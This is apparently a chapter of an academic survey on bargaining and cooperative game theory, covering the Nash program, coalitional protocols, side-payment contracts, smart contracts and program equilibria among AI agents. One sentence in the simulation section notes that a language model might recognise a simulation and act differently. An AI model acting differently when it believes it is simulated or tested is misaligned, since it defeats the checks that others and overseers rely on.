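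## Can explicit bargaining games reproduce the cooperative solutions?

When theorists disagreed about how to divide gains among agents that cannot pay each other, Harsanyi advised modeling the bargaining itself. Nash had already done this for two players. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950), a RAND Corporation paper that became a journal article in 1953, derives the same division in two ways. The first starts from properties that a solution should have. The second treats the steps of the negotiation as moves in a non-cooperative game and looks for the equilibrium. The attempt to do the same for other cooperative solutions is now known as the Nash program. Most of this work assumes that everyone knows what each coalition can earn, and we assume the same of A, B and C in what follows.

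The division Nash derived is the Nash bargaining solution. If a deal gives A and B utilities u_A and u_B, and they get d_A and d_B without one, the solution is the deal that maximizes

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B).

*Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) lists the four conditions that lead to this product. The solution must leave no gains unused and treat players in identical positions equally. It must not depend on the units or zero point of anyone's utility scale. If the players lose some options but keep the one they would have chosen, they must still choose it.

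When A and B divide 60 credits and care only about the expected amount, the product of their utilities is largest when each gets 30. If B is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of its share, the product is largest when A gets 40 and B gets 20.

### Two demands at once

In Nash's demand game, A and B each name an amount without seeing the other's. If the amounts add up to 60 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Every exact split of the 60 is a Nash equilibrium, because if A demands 50, B can do no better than demand 10. Both agents demanding 60 is an equilibrium too, since neither can get more than zero by changing only its own demand.

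To choose among these equilibria, Nash "smoothed" the game by making the chance of a deal fall gradually as the demands rise. In Serrano's version, the agents are slightly unsure how much money there is. Suppose adding one credit to either demand reduces the chance of a deal by a small fraction r of its current level. For an agent that demands x, the extra credit raises the payoff from a deal by a fraction 1/x. So the agent raises its demand when 1/x is greater than r and lowers it when 1/x is less than r. Since r is the same for both agents, their demands must be equal in equilibrium, and they approach 30 each as the uncertainty disappears.

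If B's utility is the square root of its share x, one more credit raises that utility by a fraction of only about 1/(2x). B then stops at half of A's demand, which gives A 40 credits and B 20, the same split that maximizes the product of their utilities.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called this argument ingenious and mathematically sound but could not see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, object more specifically that the smoothing already treats the players symmetrically. They show that if excessive demands can hurt one player's prospects more than the other's, any efficient division that gives both players something can be the stable one. For example, if B's chance of payment falls twice as fast as A's, A gets 40 and B gets 20, even though neither is risk-averse.

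Duman and Trockel conclude that the equal division is no more stable than the other divisions. But a deal over 60 credits normally succeeds or fails for both agents at once, so r should be the same for both. Nash's smoothing is the natural choice in that case, although the equal split depends on it.

### Taking turns

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model gets a single answer without any uncertainty about the money. A makes an offer, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, B makes an offer in the next round, and they keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both agents discount the money by a factor δ for each round of delay.

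Let x be the share that a proposer keeps. The responder could refuse, become the proposer and keep x one round later, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore offers exactly δx. The two shares add up to 1, so x + δx = 1 and

x = 1 / (1 + δ).

When δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 of the total. A keeps 31.6 of the 60 credits and B gets 28.4.

To see that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any such equilibrium and m the smallest. A responder never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. A responder always accepts more than δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. Subtracting gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal. The game has many other Nash equilibria, but they rely on threats that a player would not carry out.

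As δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and each agent gets 30. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the limit is the Nash bargaining solution even when the players are risk-averse. Suppose again that B's utility is the square root of its share. When δ is 0.9, A gets 42.1 and B gets 17.9 if A goes first, and A gets 37.9 and B gets 22.1 if B goes first. Serrano points out that the two splits always have the same product of utilities, here about 178. As δ rises, both splits approach the one with the highest product, which gives A 40 and B 20.

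A more patient agent does better. If A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, A gets 42.9 of the 60 if it makes the first offer. An AI agent's patience presumably depends on how urgently its principal needs the work. But δ can also stand for the probability that talks continue after a refusal, and whoever runs the negotiation can set that probability for everyone.

### Three agents and a random proposer

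With three agents, the bargaining also determines which agents join the coalition. In Akira Okada's 1996 model, a randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition and a division of its earnings. If everyone invited accepts, the deal takes effect. If anyone refuses, a new round begins and a proposer is again chosen at random.

Theorists usually look for stationary equilibria of these games, in which an agent's plan depends on the current offer and on who is still bargaining, but not on earlier rounds. Serrano explains that without this restriction, if each agent has a veto, the agents can sustain a great many outcomes through elaborate rewards and punishments.

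In the original example, any pair earns 60 and all three earn 120. Suppose that δ = 0.9 and that all three always agree immediately. Before the draw, each agent expects a third of the 120, or 40. An agent that refuses an offer waits a round for a new draw, which is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 to it now, so it accepts any offer of at least 36.

A proposer that invites both of the others gives them 72 in total and keeps 48. If it invites only one, it gives away 36 of the 60 and keeps 24. So it invites both, which confirms the assumption that all three agree. Each agent gets 48 one time in three and 36 otherwise, an average of 40. This average equals the Shapley value, and the division (48, 36, 36) is in the core. *Coalitional Bargaining Games with Random Proposers* proves that a symmetric game with a non-empty core has no other symmetric stationary equilibrium, for any discount factor.

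Suppose instead that each pair earns 100. If pairs form, each agent expects 100/3 = 33.3 before the draw and accepts any offer of at least 30. A proposer that invites one agent keeps 100 − 30 = 70, while one that invites both keeps 120 − 60 = 60. So two agents work together and split the money 70 and 30, the third gets nothing, and the total is 100 instead of the possible 120. The proposer leaves out the third agent because it would add only 20 to what the pair earns but refuse any offer under 30.

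For all three to agree every time, the last agent must add at least as much as it has to be given to accept. If a pair earns a, this requires 120 − a ≥ 40δ, so a can be at most 84 when δ is 0.9. As δ approaches 1, this limit falls to 80, which is also the largest a for which the core is non-empty.

In the version where pairs earn 90, the proposer is indifferent between inviting one agent and inviting both. In equilibrium it invites both one time in three, and the three agents together earn 100 on average. The first accepted offer is final, so the endless counter-offers that came with the empty core cannot arise.

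### Protocols for the Shapley value and the core

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's 1996 model changes what happens after a refusal. A proposer, again chosen at random, makes an offer to everyone still bargaining. If anyone refuses, the same group continues with probability ρ. Otherwise, the proposer drops out, taking its resources with it, and the rest continue.

Suppose that ρ is 0, pairs earn 60, and A is the proposer. If B or C refuses, A is out. B and C can then earn 60 together, and whichever of them proposes can keep all of it, because the other would earn nothing alone. Each therefore expects 30 after a refusal, so A has to offer them 30 each. A keeps 60, which is the amount A adds to what B and C can earn together. Each agent is equally likely to propose, so each agent's average payoff is (60 + 30 + 30) / 3 = 40.

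If pairs earn 100, B and C would expect 50 each after a refusal. A has to offer them that much and keeps just 20, so proposing is now a disadvantage. The average payoff is still 40. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the average payoff in a stationary equilibrium is the Shapley value for any ρ below 1, provided that adding members never lowers a coalition's worth. Serrano reports that the result also holds when strategies need not be stationary, if ρ is low enough (at most 1/2 for three agents).

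In 1989, Faruk Gul derived the Shapley value from a bargaining game in which agents meet two at a time. When one accepts the other's offer, it sells its resources and leaves, and the buyer continues with both sets. Stationary equilibria in which every meeting ends in a sale give payoffs close to the Shapley value when the agents are very patient.

Serrano lists more than 20 papers on the core and related ideas, including a 1994 paper by Motty Perry and Philip Reny. In these models, one agent typically leads by making proposals to assemble a coalition. The modeller has to neutralize the leader's advantage to obtain the whole core rather than just the part that favours the leader.

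Unequal chances of proposing can also select a particular division in the core. *Noncooperative selection of the core* (2002) matches every division in the core with its own random-proposer game. In the original example, if A proposes with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6, their expected payoffs are those fractions of the 120, or 60, 40 and 20. In the published version of the paper on random proposers, Okada (2011) found that any efficient equilibrium is a Nash bargaining solution with unequal weights and lies in the core.

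### How much the protocol matters

Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta (1993) let the first agent that refuses an offer make the next one, which strengthens the responders. If pairs earn 60, a proposer that keeps x has to offer each of the others 0.9x, so x + 1.8x = 120 and x = 42.9. Kawamori (2006), in *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers*, treats this model and Okada's as two extremes of a single model in which the chance of proposing depends on who refused last.

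The table compares the three protocols. The discount factor is 0.9 in the first two, and ρ is 0 in the third. Each entry lists the proposer's payoff first.

| Protocol | Pairs earn 60 | Pairs earn 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance selects each proposer | 48, 36, 36 | 70, 30, 0 |
| Whoever refuses proposes next | 42.9, 38.6, 38.6 | 52.6, 47.4, 0 |
| A refused proposer drops out | 60, 30, 30 | 20, 50, 50 |

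When pairs earn 60, all three agents work together under every protocol, and the average payoffs are the same if each agent is equally likely to propose first. When pairs earn 100, which coalition forms depends on the protocol. The characteristic function is the same in each column, so it cannot determine which coalition forms.

Serrano gives an example where the agents' positions differ. A can earn 54 with either B or C, all three together can earn 60, and B and C can't earn anything without A. If a proposer drops out when its offer is refused, A gets 60 when it proposes and 27 when B or C does, an average of 38. In another protocol, A always proposes and renegotiates separately with each agent that refuses. A then gets 54, and B and C get 3 each.

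Even with two agents, different protocols give different results. If A is risk-neutral and B's utility is the square root of its share of the 60, Rubinstein's protocol gives A about 40 when the agents are patient. In Hervé Moulin's 1984 protocol, the agents bid for the right to propose, and the winning bid becomes the probability that the other agent can answer a bad offer with an ultimatum. This gives A 37.1. In the protocol from *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024), all the agents propose an outcome together with a claim about how good it is for each of them, and they can challenge inflated claims. This gives A 45.

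Harsanyi's remedy can therefore shift a dispute from the solution to the bargaining rules without settling it. In the game where A and B can earn 30 each together, while C can get 48 by giving its partner 12, one would expect A and B to ignore C. They do so when proposers are chosen at random, and each gets almost 30 as δ approaches 1. But if a proposer drops out when its offer is refused, A risks being left out while B works with C, so it can keep nothing when it proposes. A gets 12 when B proposes and 30 when C does, for an average of 14. B also averages 14, and C averages 32. This is even further from the expected result than the λ-transfer value, which gives each player 20.

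Serrano largely accepts that the results depend on the bargaining protocol. He is reluctant to call these results "non-cooperative foundations", because the term suggests a robustness that a detailed bargaining game often lacks. In his view, a solution's axioms are its foundation, and the games show what kind of negotiation leads to it. He also warns that finding some game with the right equilibrium proves little, because such a game exists for every solution. The game only has to pay out any division in the solution that the players unanimously agree on, and give everyone a bad outcome otherwise.

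This is a reasonable defence of the program as a way to understand solutions. But to predict a division, an analyst has to know the protocol, and most human negotiations don't have a written one.

### What the games leave to an enforcer

All of these games assume that an accepted offer takes effect. When A offers 36 each to B and C and they accept, the game ends, but it includes no reason for A to pay. Nash's umpire has to hold players to their demands as well as to the deal, because otherwise two agents that had asked for 70 in total would lower their demands and try again.

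Other protocols need further enforcement. In Gul's game, a buyer must gain control of the resources it has paid for. In Hart and Mas-Colell's game, a rejected proposer must stay out even when everyone would gain by letting it back in.

Serrano argues that non-cooperative theory relies on an enforcer too, since something must ensure that the players' moves lead to the stated outcome. Serrano adds in a 2021 survey that non-cooperative models of coalition formation often assume binding agreements. These are fair points about how theorists divide the field, but they do not help B if A can keep the money. The bargaining games explain how the agents divide their earnings, but penalties, deposits or future dealings must still give them a reason to keep the agreement.

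### Publishing the protocol

A platform where AI agents negotiate can remove much of the uncertainty about the protocol by announcing who may propose and what follows a refusal, and by using software to reject any message that breaks the rules. In the 2021 survey, Serrano calls the deliberate choice of such rules "bargaining design". He suggests telling European Union members that one of them will be chosen at random to make the actual proposal on joint funding, so that each prepares one the others would accept. Vicente Salas-Fumás has objected that the Nash program gives too little weight to the costs of carrying out a solution.

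Delay may matter little to software agents that can exchange offers in milliseconds, but if it doesn't matter at all, they have no reason to settle. The platform can give them one by ending the talks with some probability after each refusal. A probability of 10% has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9.

In *Markovian Embeddings for Coalitional Bargaining Games*, Cipolina-Kun (2023) studies learning agents that may not propose a coalition again once someone has refused it, and argues that this rule leads to agreement most efficiently. Under this rule, the agents also need a record of past refusals, because the current offer alone doesn't determine what can happen next.

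Adding this rule to the random-proposer game in which pairs earn 60 gives the proposer a much larger share. If B or C refuses the three-way job, only pairs remain, and each agent expects 60/3 = 20 from the next round. B and C therefore accept 18 each, and the proposer keeps 84 instead of 48. A platform that adopted the rule to save time would make the first offer nearly an ultimatum.

The operator could also favour its own agents by letting them propose more often. Publishing each agent's probability of being chosen to propose would at least let other principals see the bias before they join.

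Agents may also make deals outside the protocol. Suppose each pair can earn 100 and the platform removes proposers whose offers are refused, so that each agent expects 40. Before the talks begin, A and B could sign a contract to work as a pair for 50 each. The protocol produces the Shapley value only if the agents cannot get such a contract enforced, for instance because the platform controls access to the clients.

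### In the laboratory

The predictions also assume that responders accept any offer that is better than waiting, which experimenters can test on people. In *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, Nash (2008) proposed a model in which players form coalitions by accepting one another as agents. If B accepts A, A negotiates with C on behalf of both. Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten tested the method in the laboratory in 2012. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) compared two mechanisms for the Shapley value. Other experimenters have tested a variant of the demand game and compared rules for bargaining in legislatures. Serrano's 2021 survey still lists how these mechanisms perform in the laboratory and in the field among the open questions.

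If responders insist on an equal share of whatever their coalition earns, the same coalitions form, but the money is divided differently. When pairs earn 60, the proposer still prefers the three-way job, which gives it 40 instead of the 30 it would get in a pair, but it no longer keeps 48. When pairs earn 100, it still prefers a pair, which gives it 50 instead of the 40 it would get from the three-way job. Equal splits in an experiment would therefore be evidence against the predicted division of 70 and 30, but not against the prediction that two agents will leave the third out.

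## If agreements are enforced, will the players reach an efficient one?

In the random-proposer game, two agents formed a pair and earned 100, although all three together could have earned 120. Everyone knew the payoffs, and every contract was enforceable. This outcome conflicts with a claim that economists trace to Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost. The claim is that people whose actions affect one another should reach an efficient agreement if rights are well defined, bargaining costs nothing and contracts are binding. An agreement is efficient if no alternative could improve on it for everybody. When people can pay each other freely, the efficient agreement is the one with the largest total gain.

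Suppose A can run a job that earns it 20 but slows a server that B uses, which costs B 50. If A has the right to run the job, B can pay A 30 not to run it. If B has the right to a fast server, A can't afford to buy permission. The job doesn't run in either case, and the right only determines whether B pays A.

### Why a group may break up

*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) tests the claim in a model where members of a coalition can enforce any agreement at no cost. All the players start in one coalition. Any group may leave to form its own, but it cannot return or make agreements with the players it left. Members of a coalition choose their actions together, and the coalitions play a Nash equilibrium against each other.

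Ray and Vohra work backwards from the grouping in which everyone is alone, which cannot break up any further. For each larger grouping, they ask whether some coalition would gain by leaving, taking into account whether it would then split and whether the players left behind would. This replaces the fixed gamma and delta rules with a prediction of how the players would regroup. If several stable outcomes could follow, the coalition may hope for the one it likes best, but only if any other groups that have to move would also want to.

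Ray and Vohra's three-player example works like the public-good game described earlier. Each player gets 2.6 if all act alone. If one player leaves the others, it gets 3.7 and the other two get 2.7 each by staying together, which is more than they would get by splitting up. No agreement among all three gives everyone 3.7, so somebody always leaves, even though a different outcome would make all three better off. Ray and Vohra proved that the inefficiency persists under small changes in the payoffs, and they report that it also persists when members of a coalition can pay each other.

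The cartel described earlier, where the price is 30 minus the units sold and each unit costs 6, holds together with three sellers but not with five.

| Grouping | Profit of each cartel | Profit per agent, if shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 144 | 28.8 |
| A alone, four together | 64 | 64 for A, 16 for the others |
| A alone, two pairs | 36 | 36 for A, 18 for the others |
| All separate | 16 | 16 |

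If A leaves and the other four stay together, they get 16 each, so they do better by splitting into two pairs, which gives them 18 each. The pairs are stable, because if one broke up, the other would too and everyone would get 16. A therefore leaves, since it can expect 36 instead of the 28.8 it would get by staying. The sellers' total profit falls from 144 to 108, although their customers benefit. Ray and Vohra calculate that the outcome must be inefficient for the sellers when there are five to eight of them, but that an efficient agreement is possible with up to four, or with nine.

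The others could invite A back, pay it 40 and keep 26 each, so all five would gain. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that their model neglects this possibility, but add that the bargaining might not end there. B would be getting 26 when it could get 36 as the outsider, so B might leave next. Coase's claim therefore depends on whether players who leave can return, and on what stops the next one from leaving.

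### Promises that distort incentives

With two players and a single Nash equilibrium, every agreement in Ray and Vohra's theory is efficient. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version published in 2005), Jackson and Wilkie found that even two players can fail to reach an efficient outcome if they write their contracts separately. In their model, the players first simultaneously announce binding promises of the form "if these actions are played, I will pay you this much". The promises bind without anyone having to accept them. The players then choose their actions.

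Coase's claim holds in this model when only one player's actions affect the other, as with the server. It can fail when each player's actions affect the other. Suppose A and B use the same database, and each can spend 50 to check it for errors. The first check is worth 40 to each player, and the second is worth another 30 to each.

| | B checks | B doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets −10, B gets 40 |
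| **A doesn't check** | A gets 40, B gets −10 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The apparent solution is for each agent to promise to pay the other 20 if the other checks. It is then an equilibrium for both agents to check, and the two payments cancel out.

But A can do better with a different promise. Suppose B still promises 20 if A checks, while A promises B 11 for each check that either of them makes. If B checks, A gets 18 by checking too and 29 by not checking. If B doesn't check, A gets −1 by checking and 0 otherwise. So A won't check. B knows this and checks, because checking leaves it with 1 instead of 0. A's promise has given A a reason not to check, and the total falls from 40 to 30.

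Jackson and Wilkie measure this temptation by the solo payoff, the most a player could secure if only that player could make promises. Here it is 30, because A could do nothing itself and pay B just over 10 to check. B's promises can't prevent this, since A can promise to return any money it receives from B and then add its own offer. Each agent must therefore get at least 30 in any equilibrium with predictable promises and actions, but together they can earn only 40, so no such equilibrium exists. The remaining equilibria involve random promises and are inefficient.

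Not every Prisoner's Dilemma has this problem. As before, let T, R and P be the payoffs from cheating a cooperative partner, mutual cooperation and mutual cheating, and let S be the cheated partner's payoff. If mutual cooperation gives the highest total, Jackson and Wilkie's conditions imply that side payments can support it when

R ≥ T + S − P.

The database game fails this test because 20 is less than 40 − 10 − 0. The earlier exchange of datasets just passes, with 30 on both sides of the inequality. In both games, cheating is always better for each agent when no promises are possible, so knowing that a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma isn't enough to predict what contracts will achieve.

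### More players and the right to refuse

Jackson and Wilkie found that with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that gives everyone at least as much as some Nash equilibrium of the original game, because a player can now commit to an action. Suppose A promises to pay B and C 1,000 each if it fails to check the database. If B were the only other player, it could cancel the commitment by promising to give the 1,000 back. With C also in the game, B would have to give A 2,000 to cancel the commitment, but would receive only 1,000.

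Two agents can get the same benefit by adding a third party that holds deposits in escrow. However, every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains possible, including the bad ones. The result also assumes that players change their promises one at a time. If B and C act together, they receive 2,000 and can return all of it. Jackson and Wilkie note that allowing such coalitions brings back limits like those in the two-player case, so an escrow holder that makes private deals with one side would help little.

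Another remedy is to let players refuse contracts. According to *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), Ellingsen and Paltseva added a stage in which players decide whether to sign the proposed contracts, and showed that efficient equilibria then always exist.

*Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) shows that the outcome depends on how players can refuse payments. Suppose A and B announce their promises and which payments they will accept at the same time. To stop A from skipping its check, B must be willing to accept money from A when only B checks. A can exploit this by promising to pay B 15 in that case and refusing all payments from B. A then skips the check and gets 40 − 15 = 25, instead of 20.

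Yamada's solution is to make the contracts interdependent. Each player's acceptance depends on what the others have promised, and all payments are void unless everyone accepts. If A changes its promise, B's acceptance lapses and both expect to earn nothing, as in the original game. Interdependent contracts support efficient outcomes with any number of players. They also work when players cannot promise more than they earn in the game, provided the original game has an equilibrium in which nobody makes a loss.

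### Paying in small steps

Players may not be able to cancel each other's promises. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) instead limits how much anyone can promise at once. In each round, the players make small binding promises and then vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with the promises made so far.

In one of their examples, restated here, A and B each choose between an old and a new data format. If both keep the old one, they get nothing. If both switch, A gains 10 and B loses 3. If only one switches, each loses 2. With a single round of unlimited promises, A needs to promise B only 1 to make both switching an equilibrium, because if A switches, B then loses 2 whether or not it switches too. B ends up worse off than if both had kept the old format, and A has no reason to offer more.

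If promises are limited to one credit per round, A can promise one more credit in each of six rounds, which leaves A with 4 and B with 3. If A departs from the plan, B stops the process and both keep the old format. This threat remains credible because switching alone costs 2, which is more than any single promise.

Geffner and colleagues proved that a method of this kind works for almost any Nash equilibrium, except those that a tiny promise could destroy. With a suitable limit, the players can reach any division of the largest possible total that gives everyone more than they would get in the original equilibrium. But this proves only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and the players still have to agree on a division. Geffner and colleagues suggest splitting the gains equally by default.

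### When both sides must confirm

Requiring everyone's consent prevents one player from imposing a bad contract, but it can also prevent the players from replacing a bad contract with a better one. In *Negotiated Binding Agreements* (Gavan, 2025), each negotiator proposes their own action in every round, and the agreement becomes binding when all of them repeat their proposals. They have complete information and lose nothing by waiting, but they may still confirm an inefficient agreement because each expects the others to reject anything better.

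Suppose A and B negotiate how many units each will sell, the price is 30 minus the total number sold, and each unit costs A 10 and B 6. Without an agreement, A would earn about 28 and B about 87 in the Nash equilibrium. Gavan's result allows an agreement that is worse for both, in which A sells 16 units and B sells 4, so A earns nothing and B earns 16. If B expects A to insist on 16 units, selling 4 is the best that B can do. The result rules out agreements in which B earns less than 16, so it is more restrictive than many results in which players may threaten anything. In Gavan's model, players can propose only actions that they might eventually agree to.

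Letting A and B change their negotiating strategies together can restore efficiency, but Gavan shows that it can also leave no equilibrium at all.

### Hold-up

Even if each pair bargains well, a series of separate contracts can fail through hold-up, in which one party demands better terms because the other has already made a commitment it can't take back. B was exposed to hold-up earlier, after preparing data that only A could use.

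Suppose a client will pay A 90 for a job that needs data from B and computing from C, each of which costs its supplier 36. The three agents could gain 18 in total. If A signs with B first, A must pay B at least 36 whether or not C joins. A and C then bargain over the 54 left after C's cost (90 − 36), because A owes B the same amount with or without a deal with C. If they split the 54 equally, A gets 27 and loses at least 9 after paying B. Signing with C first leads to the same problem with B, so A signs with neither.

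In *Smart Contracting in Network Markets*, Duffie and Wang (2025) remove the problem by linking the contracts. Each firm can give a "green light" to the terms it has been offered, but no contract takes effect until every firm has done so. A therefore owes B nothing unless C also agrees. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, the firms agree immediately on efficient contracts with equal gains for everyone. In the example, B and C would each receive 42 and A would keep 6. The proof covers networks without loops, such as a chain of suppliers or one firm that deals with several others.

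Linking the contracts cannot recover money that an agent spent before the negotiation. If B had already spent its 36, the gains left to divide would be 54, and an equal split would give B only 18.

### Committing first

An enforcer can also make threats credible. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models players who can use smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that hold assets and move them when coded conditions are met. A player can use one to commit to an action that would otherwise be against its interests, so choosing a contract becomes a move in the game. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025), players can commit to how they will react to one another's actions.

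When A makes B a take-it-or-leave-it offer for dividing 60, B can raise its share by committing to refuse a low offer. If B posts a deposit of 60 that it forfeits by accepting less than 59, A has to offer 59. But if A first commits to offering no more than 1, B has to accept that. If both make these commitments without seeing each other's contract, they get nothing, as when two players demand too much in Nash's demand game.

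A first mover can also reduce the total. In another example from Geffner and colleagues, A and B each decide whether to give way. If only A gives way, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If only B does, A gets 2 and B gets 0. If neither does, each loses 10, and if both do, each gets 0. A can promise to pay B 20 if A gives way while B does not. That payment would leave A worse off than if neither gave way, so A will now never give way, and B has to. A gets 2 without paying anything, and the total falls from 3 to 2. B would have been better off if it could have refused the promise in advance.

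### What the contracting rules must settle

This makes the right to reject a whole set of contracts more important than the right to reject individual payments. One way to provide that right is to let agents vote on a contract, as AI agents do in the CoopEval experiments discussed later. Jackson and Wilkie also suggest contracts that rule out any further contracts between the same parties. A platform could enforce such a clause for deposits it holds, but it can't easily stop an agent from making a commitment elsewhere.

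The order in which players commit also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. Jackson and Wilkie argue that taking turns would change little as long as each player can respond to the others' promises. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers preserve some efficient equilibria that simultaneous offers do not. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) compares different orders in games where one player has information that the other needs. AI agents can deploy a contract in milliseconds. For them, a rule that reveals all commitments together and lets every agent withdraw before any commitment binds would remove most of the advantage of committing first.

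## Can programs bind themselves by reading each other's code?

The contracts in the previous section needed an outside enforcer. Software agents may not need one, because one program can read another before either acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, modelled this as a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. A computer gives each program the text of the others and runs them all, and their outputs are the players' actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

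### Cooperating with an exact copy

Take the exchange of datasets again. A and B get 30 each if both send real data and nothing if both send filler. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 55 and the other loses 25. Suppose both submit this program:

```
if the other program's text is identical to this one:
    send real data
otherwise:
    send filler
```

The texts match, so both agents send real data and get 30. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program sends filler, so A gets at most 0. Neither agent can gain by changing its program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once. Here, unlike in the ordinary game, A's choice affects what B does.

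This design is weak because it compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other. If two companies wrote their agents separately, the agents would almost certainly fail the test, even if both companies had the same idea. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to draw up the list in advance and make sure that every program on it accepted the others.

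### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, FairBot never sends real data to a program that sends it filler.

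It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. A's program cooperates only if it can prove that B's will, and B's cooperates only if it can prove that A's will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent with these rules, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles which one occurs. The theorem applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P.

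The argument has three steps:

1. From the code of the two programs, the system can prove that if B's cooperation is provable, A cooperates, and that if A's cooperation is provable, B cooperates.
2. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. A proof of P would also prove each agent's cooperation separately, so the system can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both send real data.

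The programs cooperate rather than defect because they search for proofs of cooperation. A real program can't search forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if each program checks all proofs up to a sufficiently large length. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and can even use different proof systems, as long as the proof systems have enough in common.

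FairBot also cooperates with a program that sends real data to everyone, although it could get 55 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second test, that the other program must provably defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against programs that always cooperate. The second test needs slightly stronger axioms, because proving that FairBot would defect requires assuming that the axioms used for the first test contain no contradictions.

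Proving what a program will output is feasible if the program is short and tidy. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) write in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### Cooperating after a trial run

A's program could instead run B's program to see what it does, and then do the same. But if B's program works the same way, the two programs run each other without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result.

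Suppose ε is 0.1. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually sends real data outright, and every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so the two always cooperate. Each chain takes an average of ten runs. Against a program that always sends filler, Oesterheld's program sends real data only 10% of the time, so the other program gets an average of 5.5 instead of 30.

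In general, a program that sends real data with probability p receives real data with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Its average payoff is

55 × [ε + (1 − ε)p] − 25p,

which increases with p as long as 1 − ε is greater than 25/55. That is the same threshold as for the discount factor when A and B repeat the exchange every month. The match is no accident, because Oesterheld's program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The simulation takes the place of the previous round.

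Simulation improves on exact copying because it treats two programs alike if they behave alike. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the simulating program and the proof-based one also cooperate with each other. But a simulation is informative only if the other agent behaves in it as it will in the real exchange. In Oesterheld's model it always does, but a language model might recognize a simulation from its context and act differently.

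Simulation becomes harder with three agents. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so the process may never finish. Simulating just one of the others at random doesn't always work either. If C simulates B and B defects, the simulation doesn't show whether B is cheating or punishing A for cheating.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to calculate how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already happened, and it simulates every program in those earlier rounds. Programs in the first round act without simulating any others, so the process always ends. Without shared random numbers, simulation can still support cooperation in many games, but Cooper and colleagues prove that it can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's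 text-comparing programs can.

### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any combination of payoffs they can reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least its minimum payoff. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the data exchange, this is 0 for both agents. To reach such an equilibrium, all the players submit the same text, which contains a part for each of them and a punishment for anyone whose text is different. Theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar, older result for repeated games.

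*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. Suppose A and B can each bid for a job. A lone bidder earns 10 and the other agent nothing, but if both bid, competition leaves them with 2 each. If they decide independently whether to bid, the most they can both expect is 3.125, which they get when each bids with probability 5/8. If they toss a coin to decide which of them bids, they expect 5 each.

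The agents can toss the coin themselves, without a third party. Each agent's commitment includes a number it picks at random between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines who bids. If A picks its number uniformly, B can't influence the result, and vice versa. An agent that refuses to take part faces a rival that always bids, so it gets 2 at most. The commitments are voluntary in the sense that either agent can still play the original game without making one.

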